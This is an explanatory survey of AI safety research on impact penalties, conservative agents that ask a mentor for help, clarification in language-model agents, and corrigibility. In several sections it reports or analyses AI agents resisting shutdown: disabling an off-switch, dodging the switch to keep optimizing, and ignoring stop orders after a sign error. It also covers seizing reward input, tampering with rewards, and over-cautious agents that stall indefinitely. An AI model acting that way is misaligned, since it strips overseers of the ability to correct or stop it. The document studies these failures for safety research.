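In Proposition 3.3, the default policy is the reference point. Its value doesn't depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it can't change which plan is best, whichever default policy the designer chooses. The choice does matter when a penalty counts only losses, or counts gains as if they were losses, as practical penalties do.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three reference points in their 2018 experiments:

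- The starting state led agents with relative reachability or an AUP-style measure to take the sushi, because eating it would change the world from how it began.
- The state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted led to a problem they call offsetting. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise have broken. Many versions then put the vase back to cancel the penalty for having saved it.
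- The state that would have resulted from doing nothing at the latest step avoided both problems.

The comparison with the latest step handles delayed effects poorly. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything further, so at the moment of impact there is no difference to penalize. Designers can simulate what would follow from each action, but this only partly corrects the problem. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to open a door to leave for the shop, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, but after that a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

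Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. The same comparison made agents put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and replacing the vase both undo an effect of the agent's own action, and a measure of change alone can't be used to determine which effect people want undone. An agent with some idea of what people value would have a basis for treating the two cases differently.

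Sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. A penalty measured against that outcome does not penalize the car for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but then the designer has to specify a different default for each kind of task.

The same choices affect whether an agent accepts being switched off. Disabling its off-switch increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. In the 2018 tests, agents with such a penalty and the never-acted reference point disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change, including gains, did not. The delayed-revelation theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent can't affect when or whether people correct it. Without that assumption, an agent that values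 being able to achieve many objectives may resist shutdown.

Even a penalty on gains can be too weak if it is calculated only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step counts as a small change because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the second. With the discount factor they used, the penalty is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being switched off. The simplest version of AUP failed their off-switch test for this reason.

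### Whose options count

The penalties described so far measure what the agent can do later. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) argues that such penalties can miss harm to others. For example, a robot that takes an axe from a shared toolshed and carries it around all day keeps its own options open, but everyone else who needs the axe has to wait.

Their agent has a probability distribution over value functions, which measure how good each state would be for the others in the environment. When it finishes its task, it receives extra reward based on how good the final state is for them. The researchers offer several ways to calculate this reward, including the average over the possible value functions, the worst case, and an average that gives no credit for improvements over the starting state. Designing the penalty therefore again requires a choice between averaging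 and pessimism, as well as a reference point.

### Pausing before the irreversible step

An impact penalty is usually part of the reward function, so it counts against every plan that includes an irreversible step. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* criticizes this and proposes that an agent begin a plan that may have a large impact, pause when it is about to destroy an option, and learn more about the reward before continuing.

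They propose leaving the penalty out of the agent's planning and applying it only when the agent picks its next action. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of an action without any penalty, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0)\big].$$

The average runs over the agent's distribution of possible rewards *r*, and the penalty counts only losses.

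Suppose the detour is blocked, so the robot can either cross the patch or leave the box where it is, which is worth 0. Delivering the box earns a reward of 10, and crossing the patch incurs a penalty of 12. If the penalty is part of the reward, the whole plan is worth −2 and the robot never loads the box. If the penalty is instead applied when the robot chooses each action, it loads the box and drives to the edge of the patch, since neither step destroys anything, and stops there. If the owner then tells it that the plants don't matter, the average loss falls to zero and the robot is one step from finishing.

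The rule can also make the robot pause for too long. Suppose rewards lose 1% of their value per step. At the edge of the patch, crossing is worth 10 before the penalty, and waiting one step and then crossing seems to be worth 9.9. Any penalty above 0.1 makes the robot wait, and at the next step it faces the same comparison. Without a deadline or an answer, it waits forever. Unlike the delayed-revelation theorem, the rule doesn't account for how likely an answer is.

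The researchers tried the rule in a simulated kitchen. Flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast, but no step can be reversed. When one source of evidence favoured cake and the other favoured toast, the ideal agent would make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. The two versions of the researchers' own method for combining the evidence kept the best balance between the dishes, though their agents occasionally did nothing.

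What the agent should preserve depended on which objectives it considered possible. If the person might want pasta instead, even making dough would be a mistake, and the agent should save the flour. The researchers did not test whether the agent would ask which dish to make.

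## Whether a conservative agent can also ask for help

Stopping at the edge of the patch is only useful if somebody then tells the robot whether to go on. Defenders of objective uncertainty argue that a conservative agent can only refuse, whereas an uncertain one has a reason to ask and can be less cautious once it has an answer.

They are right about a robot that plans for the worst case. If a question takes up owner time worth 1, as before, asking yields +2 in the worst case, while the detour always yields +3. The robot therefore takes the detour without asking, and would do so however little of the owner's time the question took.

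A minimax-regret robot asks, because asking falls short of the best available plan by 1 whether or not she values the plants, while the detour can fall short by 7 and the shortcut by 53. This robot would accept a penalty of up to 7 for the answer, more than the 5.3 that an averaging robot would accept. It uses no probabilities, so its incentive to ask doesn't come from averaging. But it isn't an example of plain conservatism either, because its planning relies on getting an answer.

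A designer can also give a cautious agent a separate rule for asking for help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states the agent can't leave unaided, and calls for help if it ends up in one. Its example is a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. A person can put that object back, but the box-carrying robot has to ask before it crosses, because nobody can restore the plants.

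### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that does this. Its beliefs concern world-models. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so two world-models can disagree about what earns reward as well as about how the garden works. At each step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

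1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It keeps the most probable world-models, starting from the top, until their combined probability exceeds a number *β* between 0 and 1.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward when judged by the least favourable world-model it has kept.
4. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the next action. The mentor can be a person or a policy that people already know to be safe.

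To make this last decision, the agent randomly draws one world-model from its posterior and one guess about how the mentor behaves from a second posterior, which is based on the mentor's past choices. Let *X* be the reward the mentor would earn if both draws were correct, *Y* the worst-case value from the third step, and *Z* a random positive number. The mentor takes over if *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero, meaning every plan looks worthless in the worst case.

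In the garden example, rescaling the rewards so that −50 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1 puts the detour at about 0.88. The robot has one world-model in which crossing is harmless (probability 0.9) and one in which it is harmful (0.1). At *β* = 0.8, it keeps only the first and drives over the plants, while at *β* = 0.95 it keeps both and takes the detour.

Suppose the more pessimistic robot thinks the owner is as likely to cross as to go around, and draws *Z* uniformly from 0 to 2. Handing over to the owner can beat the detour only if the robot draws both the harmless world-model and an owner who crosses, and then by 0.12. If the robot treats each trip separately, it hands over to her on about 2.6% of trips.

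If she crosses and the full reward follows, the robot rules out the world-model that predicts harm and takes the shortcut from then on. A conservative agent can therefore ask for help and become less cautious afterwards. But if she goes around, the robot learns nothing about the plants, because both world-models predict the same reward for the detour. In an assistance game, her choice would itself be evidence of what she wants.

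The robot asks because the mentor might earn more than its cautious plan would, not to protect the plants, which the detour already does. This is still plain conservatism, even though the robot has a posterior and learns from what it sees, because its rule doesn't involve calculating how an answer would improve its later decisions.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that pessimism is safer than averaging. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another it is the operator's satisfaction. An averaging agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right, much as the delivery robot gained by destroying one patch to learn about the other nine. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models leaves the keyboard alone, because seizing it would earn little reward under the second.

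### Unprecedented events and the mentor's level

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results about this agent. Their safety theorem covers any event *E* that has not happened yet, such as somebody crossing the patch. Let *μ* be the true environment, and let *μ*<sub>*E*</sub> be a world-model that matches it until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If *w*(*μ*<sub>*E*</sub>) is the agent's prior probability for that world-model, then

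$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The proof works because *μ* and *μ*<sub>*E*</sub> make the same predictions until *E* happens, so no earlier observation can distinguish them. If *β* is high enough, the agent probably keeps *μ*<sub>*E*</sub> in its set throughout. Any plan that would cause *E* then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan, or hands over to the mentor if every plan scores zero.

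The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it. However, the agent's world-models must include the true environment and every other environment that can be computed within some limit on time and memory. A program must also be able to recognize the event within a similar limit. The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w*(*μ*<sub>*E*</sub>) is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a *β* of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, which should raise the probability of the true environment.

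The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot may also refuse to be the first to open a harmless new gate. The protection ends once there is a precedent. If the owner crosses a patch while she is in control, "somebody crosses a patch" is no longer unprecedented. "Somebody crosses the roses" may still be unprecedented, but the world-model for that more specific event probably has a lower prior, so the robot would need a higher *β*.

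The other result is that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small gap, and the probability of asking falls to zero. This requires that the mentor's true policy be among the agent's guesses and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of *β*.

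Neither result makes the agent practical. Its calculations are intractable unless the set of world-models is very simple, and the performance result doesn't limit how long the agent can take to match the mentor. That result also compares the agent with how the mentor would do from the agent's current situation, so if the robot had already ruined the garden, it would only need to do as well as its owner could in a ruined garden.

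### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no world-models. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. It never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

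The mentor follows a fixed policy *π*<sup>*m*</sup>, which need not be the best one. The main assumption, local generalization, is that her advice carries over to similar situations. If a list of *n* numbers describes each situation, and *μ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*, *a*) is the payoff of action *a* in situation *x* at round *t*, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

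The left side is the change in safety if the agent does in *x* what the mentor would do in *x*′. The right side grows with the distance between the two situations at rate *L*.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help at a rate falling to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into ever smaller sections, each with its own safe action. The agent has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

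They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm uses her answers to give more weight to candidate policies that match what she does. It proposes an action from these policies, then finds the most similar past situation in which she chose that action when asked. If that situation is more than a set distance from the current one, the agent asks her what to do. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning.

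Suppose the robot describes each patch by the height of its plants and treats a difference of up to 5 cm as familiar. The owner has crossed plants 10 cm high and gone around plants 14 cm high. If the robot proposes to cross 12 cm plants, it goes ahead, because they are only 2 cm taller than the ones she crossed. If it proposes to cross 18 cm plants, it asks, because they are 8 cm taller than the ones she crossed, and her detour around the 14 cm plants doesn't count as support for crossing.

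This test would fail if the description left out a relevant feature. If the patches contain either weeds or roses and the robot describes them only by height, it can't tell the two apart, and it could cross roses because its owner once crossed weeds. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to know the full description, but it does need to measure how close a new situation is to earlier ones.

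### Bounds on loss and on questions

The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes by learning the mentor's policy. It limits the harm of each mistake with the distance test, since a familiar situation can differ only slightly from one where the mentor chose the same action.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, it can't tell which is which.

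They measure loss by starting the mentor and the agent in the same place and comparing the total reward each collects. The robot's loss therefore keeps growing for as long as its owner would still have had a garden. This measure corrects the weakness in Cohen and Hutter's comparison. The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of steps *T*, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Result | What the loss measures | Loss compared with the mentor | Number of questions |
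|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Extra chance of a catastrophe over all *T* steps | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |
| Irreversible environments (2025) | Total reward lost over all *T* steps | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The extra chance of a catastrophe falls to zero as *T* grows. In the second row, the total loss and the number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*, so the loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question also fall to zero.

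The rate of questions can fall very slowly. If one number describes each situation, the 2025 bound gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps, again leaving out constants. With ten numbers, it gives about 534,000. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on asking every time when each situation takes many numbers to describe. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that it relies on what amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is an open problem.

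### Beliefs about the mentor instead of the objective

The agent in these two papers needs no beliefs about objectives. It never sees a reward, so its behaviour depends only on the situations it meets and what the mentor does in them. The 2025 reward bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so it covers both an owner who loves her plants and one who wants them gone. Stuart Russell, the best-known advocate of objective uncertainty, co-wrote both papers.

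A policy is compatible with many objectives, so a defender can't simply treat a distribution over the mentor's policies as a distribution over her objectives in another form. An owner who goes around tall plants may love them, or she may worry that they will jam the wheels. A robot that only learns her policy has no reason to find out which. This matters when circumstances change, for example when the robot gets wheels that can't jam. A robot with beliefs about her objectives could use them to decide what to ask her, but one that had only learned her policy would just know what she did with the old wheels.

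The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If she would crush a neighbour's roses without noticing, the robot can do the same and lose nothing by this measure. Plaut and colleagues think anyone using AI where the stakes are high should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and should perhaps not use it there if no such mentor exists.

### Which question is worth asking

In all these designs, the agent can ask only what the mentor would do now. The designer controls when it asks by setting a distance or a level of pessimism. A robot that can ask many different questions also has to decide which are worth the owner's time.

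Suppose the shed has two shelves. The owner prefers one, but the robot has no idea which. A box on the shelf she prefers is worth only 0.2 more to her than a box on the other. The robot can ask about the shelf or about the plants.

| Question | Confidence in the best guess | Information gained | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she value the plants? | 90% | 0.47 bits | 5.3 |
| Which shelf does she prefer? | 50% | 1 bit | 0.1 |

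A robot that asks whenever its confidence is below 85% would ask about the shelf and drive over the plants. So would a robot that only asks the question with the greatest information gain. A robot that asks when a situation is unfamiliar can make the same mistake if it has seen many such patches of plants but never a shed with two shelves. If asking a question carries a penalty of 1, only the question about the plants has a value of information greater than the penalty.

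Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the calculation. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected value of the best action under the agent's current belief *b*, and let *b*<sub>*y*</sub> be its belief after hearing answer *y*. The net value of question *q*, which has cost *c*, is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) \;-\; V(b) \;-\; c.$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

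The formula averages over answers, but the robot could also rank questions by minimax regret. By that measure, asking about the plants would prevent a regret of 7, and asking about the shelf would prevent only 0.2. Both methods require candidate objectives, because the robot has to work out what it would do after each answer and how much that would matter to the owner. An unfamiliarity test can prompt the robot to ask, but it doesn't provide a way to compare questions like this.

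### Language-model agents built to ask

Dong and colleagues apply the formula to language models. They prompt a model to assign probabilities to the user's possible intentions, propose questions with a limited choice of answers, and predict those answers. The model then estimates its new probabilities after each possible answer.

Their tests included a guessing game with two levels of stakes. Identifying the right animal out of 100 was worth 1, and the right medical condition out of 15 was worth 10. They also tested flight recommendations and shopping requests with details removed. Across these tasks and a range of penalties for asking questions, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

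*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* treats a user's conversation with an assistant as an assistance game. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant uses these guesses to weigh asking a question against acting immediately. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

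The same assistant can also anticipate corrections. When a simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often worked out that it gained nothing by asking first. The same reasoning favours asking about the plants first, because a complaint after the robot has crossed can't save them.

This is good evidence that planning around the answer can work better than a trained habit of asking. It is weaker evidence about the effect of uncertainty itself, because the two assistants also differ in how they generate and evaluate their actions. The paper's comparison with information gain is better controlled, since both methods need a belief about the user's intent, and there too the value of information led to more success with fewer questions. A cleaner test would keep the assistant's guesses and possible questions the same and change only the rule for when to ask.

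### A measured belief or a trained habit

In these systems, asking depends on the model's stated uncertainty because the researchers wrote a procedure that links the two. That procedure can be much simpler. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate its uncertainty about a request from 0 to 1 before each action, and requires it to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a specific preference they didn't state. Under this rule, an unstated preference about shelves is as much a reason to ask as one about plants.

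*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores questions by how much they reveal about the user's hidden intent. The prompt for its clarifying model adds fixed rules, such as not asking for data the agent could look up with its tools.

Models without such a procedure often don't ask for help even when the task description is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's but left the history, the available actions and the operating instructions in place. The model could either act or ask a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science environment and 94.6% in a simulated online shop.

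These figures suggest that models don't reliably ask when they lack information about the goal. They don't show how uncertain the model was, though, since it may have guessed the task from its earlier actions. *Rational Clarification* reports a related failure in ordinary reasoning models, which asked for clarification less often as researchers increased their reasoning effort, even though more reasoning can't supply a preference the user never stated.

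An agent's request for confirmation before an irreversible step is even harder to interpret. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a TODO file. The agent opens the file, finds notes from the week's debugging that it could not recover once deleted, and asks whether the user is sure. It would ask the same question whether it doubted that the user remembered the notes or had simply learned to confirm deletions.

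The user then tells the agent to handle it and not to ask, so the agent deletes the file and saves a note that the user "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts". It has turned one irritated reply about a low-stakes file into a general rule against asking. The paper's title describes this as agents that "overgeneralize from benign interactions".

An agent that valued information could learn from the same reply without drawing that conclusion. Suppose the box-carrying robot had assumed that questions were no burden to its owner, and an irritated reply leads it to estimate the burden of each question at 5. It would still ask about the plants, because that answer is worth 5.3, but it would stop asking about the shelf, because that answer is worth only 0.1. An agent that followed the saved note would ask neither question.

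None of these results shows whether an agent asks because it is uncertain about the user's intent or because it follows a trained or written rule. Researchers could test this by keeping the model, its instructions and the irreversible action the same, and varying only how clearly earlier messages show that the user wants the action. If the agent asks less often as its measured uncertainty falls, its questions probably depend on what it believes about the user, whereas if it confirms every deletion equally often, it is probably following a rule about deletions.

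## Wrong priors and exhausted uncertainty

An agent that asks questions because it is unsure what its owner wants will stop asking once it is sure. This is a problem only if the agent is wrong, because it then stops being cautious while its actions are still dangerous. A penalty or a cap on optimization does not weaken as the agent becomes more certain.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this problem as an argument between two research organisations. CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, favours assistance games, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI thinks they won't work.

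Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out Yudkowsky's objection. In its example, an agent gives equal probability to three utility functions and starts to pursue one of them. When it sees its programmers walk towards the off-switch, it concludes that it chose the wrong one, which leaves the other two equally likely. No outcome suits both, so the agent may well prefer to shut down and leave the work to people, who know which function is right, even if they are less capable than it is. But it would do better still to avoid the switch, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then optimize that function itself.

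The same thing can happen in the garden. Suppose the owner reaches for the off-switch as the robot sets out, and the robot now thinks there is a 50% chance she values the plants. If she switches it off, she will carry the box herself by whichever route she prefers, and her effort counts as a loss of 2. If the robot dodges the switch, it can watch which way she carries her next box before making its own delivery, and the delay counts as a loss of 1.

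| Plan | Owner does not value the plants (probability 0.5) | Owner values the plants (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut now | +10 | −50 | −20 |
| Take the detour now | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Let her switch it off | +8 | +1 | +4.5 |
| Dodge the switch, watch her, then deliver | +9 | +2 | +5.5 |

Switching off is better than either route the robot could take now. But dodging is better than switching off by 1 whether or not she values the plants, so no belief about the plants would make the robot accept being switched off.

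A designer could make dodging less attractive by including the owner's dislike of disobedience as a penalty in every candidate reward function. Any penalty above 1 would be enough in this example. The robot would then obey because obedience is part of its objective, which is close to the separate rule that supporters hoped uncertainty would replace.

Making the robot believe it can't learn from the human's behaviour doesn't help either. The robot was willing to switch off only because it expected her to act on her preferences, and if she does, her behaviour is informative. If no observation can resolve the remaining uncertainty, the robot averages over it and acts on the mean reward. Arbital adds that the problem can start before the agent has finished learning, because an agent that foresees that it will eventually want no interference has a reason to avoid interference now.

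### If the agent is right, deference is unnecessary

A defender can reply that this agent does nothing wrong if it has learned what the owner wants, because avoiding shutdown then gives her a better result by her own standards. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that a robot with the correct posterior never does worse on average by departing from a human's orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug.

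Arbital accepts much of this reply. If designers could write a prior that reliably led from the available evidence to human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. They could even make it cautious while it learned by telling it true facts, such as that the world is fragile and that it will do better if it waits another month. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write such a prior. Designers who could write one could also use it more safely by letting a system learn first, examining what it had learned, and only then allowing it to act.

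A more modest defence is that an agent may remain uncertain for a long time while researchers could keep improving its prior. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because an agent that expects its present prior to lead it to one objective has an incentive to resist a new prior that would lead it to another.

For deference to last, the agent would have to expect its own reasoning to go wrong even after considering all the evidence, including that people wanted to stop it. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses, so choosing either city is evidence that he should have chosen the other. It isn't clear that any decision theory can turn this kind of reasoning into a design for an agent that accepts shutdown.

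### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when the agent's beliefs contain a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) He describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if *θ* is 0 and −50 if *θ* is 1. The human knows *θ*, and the robot considers both values equally likely.

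With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to believe the risky route is worth 2 + 52*θ*. It then expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about *θ* can change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and *θ* = 1, and these games contribute −2.5 to the expected total. Since no game earns more than 2, the expected total is negative whatever the human does.

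An off-switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey. The faulty robot treats the order to stop as more evidence about *θ* and would continue whichever value *θ* has. If the robot's code forces it to obey the order to stop, the human can order the safe route and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe route and earns 1. A faulty one heads for the risky route, receives the shutdown order on the way and stops, earning 0, so the average is 0.9.

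Forced obedience has its own weakness, because the robot may find a path that avoids the place where the human can stop it. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to take that path:

- The designer can pay the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot also shuts down and gets nothing done.
- The designer can pay it exactly what it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, for instance because the robot can put the switch's parts to another use.

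Carey chose the numbers to make the point, so the game doesn't measure how often such errors happen. The theorems about deference don't apply here because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey wants a shutdown module that is small enough for people to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system contained serious errors, and that the robot would have no incentive to remove.

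Checking the robot's model against the human's behaviour catches some errors. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period, and permanently if its model predicts the human's orders badly. But suppose the box-carrying robot's software records crossing the weeds and crossing the roses as the same action. The owner always tells it to cross the weeds, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and may then cross the roses. Carey's version is worse, because the robot confuses shutting down with another action.

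### What the theorems take for granted

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will stop whenever an alert human would tell it to. The agent must be able to work out everything the human observes and to control whether it shuts down, and the human must never ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.

Recent papers make similar assumptions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the human and the robot both know the game's parameters, including those that describe how the human makes mistakes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes that the human's preference always comes from a list of *N* possible preferences. The preference can change from round to round, even in response to what has already happened, so the robot can have something new to learn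 in every round.

Even if the robot's list of possible objectives includes the true one, it can learn the wrong objective by misreading the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from one action depends on its model of the human's whole policy, meaning what she would do under each possible objective. If the owner walks around the patch because it is muddy, but the robot assumes she would only do so to protect her plants, it will draw the wrong conclusion and become more confident in it each time she avoids the patch.

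*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents an impossibility result for agents that simply maximize expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutting down gives zero reward forever, and the proxy gives positive reward in some catastrophic states. The agent can also tamper with its rewards, replacing all later ones with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Unless tampering itself carries a very large penalty, it is worth more than shutting down in every state the agent might be in, so uncertainty about which state it is in gives the agent no reason to shut down.

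Some mismatch seems tolerable in practice. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* outperformed a model trained to ask questions, even though its model of the user differed from the simulated user in the tests. But both the user model and the simulated user were language models, so they were probably more alike than a robot's model of a person and the real person would be.

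### A confident robot in the garden

The box-carrying robot expects asking to beat acting only if *p*, the probability it assigns to harm, is above 1/53, or about 0.019. Suppose one owner in ten values the plants, but the robot believes only one in a hundred does. It estimates that the shortcut is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 8.93, so it drives over the plants without asking. At the true probability, the shortcut is worth 4 and asking 8.3. The robot therefore loses an average of 4.3 per trip compared with asking, and in one garden in ten it destroys something the owner values.

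*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a model should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. The robot follows this rule correctly, but its estimate of its own loss is wrong. The estimate is 0.53, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so the robot doesn't ask. The paper also notes that an agent can recover the most by deferring before it commits itself, and less as side effects accumulate. For example, if the robot becomes uncertain halfway across the patch, it has already crushed half the plants.

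A robot that makes the opposite mistake, believing *p* is 0.9, takes the detour without asking. It loses 5.3 per trip on average, slightly more than the overconfident robot, but all the plants survive.

Leaving out a hypothesis is worse than giving it too little weight. Suppose no candidate in the robot's reward set gives the plants any value. The worst case for the shortcut is then +10, so even a worst-case planner takes it. Evidence can't correct the omission, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. If the owner shouts, the robot has to attribute the shouting to something other than the plants' value.

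The table compares four rules. The robot that averages can ask its owner, with a penalty of 1 for asking. The quantilizer samples from the top tenth of what human drivers do, and human drivers cross the patch on 1% of trips. The last rule subtracts 8 from the proxy reward when the robot destroys the patch.

| Rule | Robot believes *p* is 0.1 | Robot believes *p* is 0.01 | Reward set leaves out the harm |
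|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with the option to ask | Asks | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |
| Worst case over the reward set | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Takes the shortcut |
| Quantilizer | Crosses on 10% of trips | Crosses on 10% of trips | Crosses on 10% of trips |
| Fixed penalty | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |

A robot may still appear uncertain when its hypotheses leave out the true objective. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It is uncertain about its objective and might ask people which colour they prefer, but every objective it considers is disastrous.

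### Whether uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimizes it hard. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford, has argued that an AI can avoid this problem by properly accounting for its uncertainty. He imagines a robot whose designer penalizes it for running over a baby. The robot avoids the baby but crushes vases that the designer also valued but forgot to mention. Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value, and estimate how often they also value objects the designer didn't list.

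Suppose a robot loses 10 points for crushing a valued object and 1 point for each extra step. If one object in twelve is valued, crushing an unknown object loses it 0.83 points on average, so it won't take even one extra step to avoid the object. If one in six is valued, the average loss is 1.67 points and it will take one extra step. If one in three is valued, the average loss is 3.33 points and it will take up to three.

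People are bad at making this estimate in advance. In Armstrong's example, they start at one in twelve, raise their estimate after seeing the damage, and stop at one in six, although in hindsight they value one object in three. A robot that notices that they keep underestimating can go straight to one in three. This works if the robot models people's biases correctly and its model can include forms of uncertainty that nobody has described yet. Armstrong isn't sure that any model could include them all.

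Once the robot has its estimate, a fixed penalty of 3.33 for each unknown object would produce the same route. Uncertainty helps earlier, when the robot infers from people's corrections that the penalty should be larger than they said.

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, doubts that this overcomes Goodhart's law. He asks why it should be safe to optimize a weighted average of several nearly right utility functions if it is dangerous to optimize one. Suppose the true function has probability 0.4 and its rivals together have 0.6. An agent maximizing the average would pass over a plan worth 0.55 under every candidate for one worth 1 under the rivals and 0 under the true function, because the second plan averages 0.6. Without further assumptions, the true function is guaranteed some influence only if its probability is above one half.

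Asking questions would help the agent avoid such a plan, since an answer is valuable when a plausible candidate scores the plan very low. Demski accepts this but expects further questions to help less and less. Eventually, the agent can't distinguish the remaining candidates with any evidence it can reasonably get, and it then optimizes their average as hard as it can. He mentions that an agent could instead multiply the candidates' scores, each raised to the power of its probability. The plan that is worthless under the true function would then score zero and lose to the one worth 0.55. This is a conservative way to combine the candidates, and it works even when the agent has nothing more to learn.

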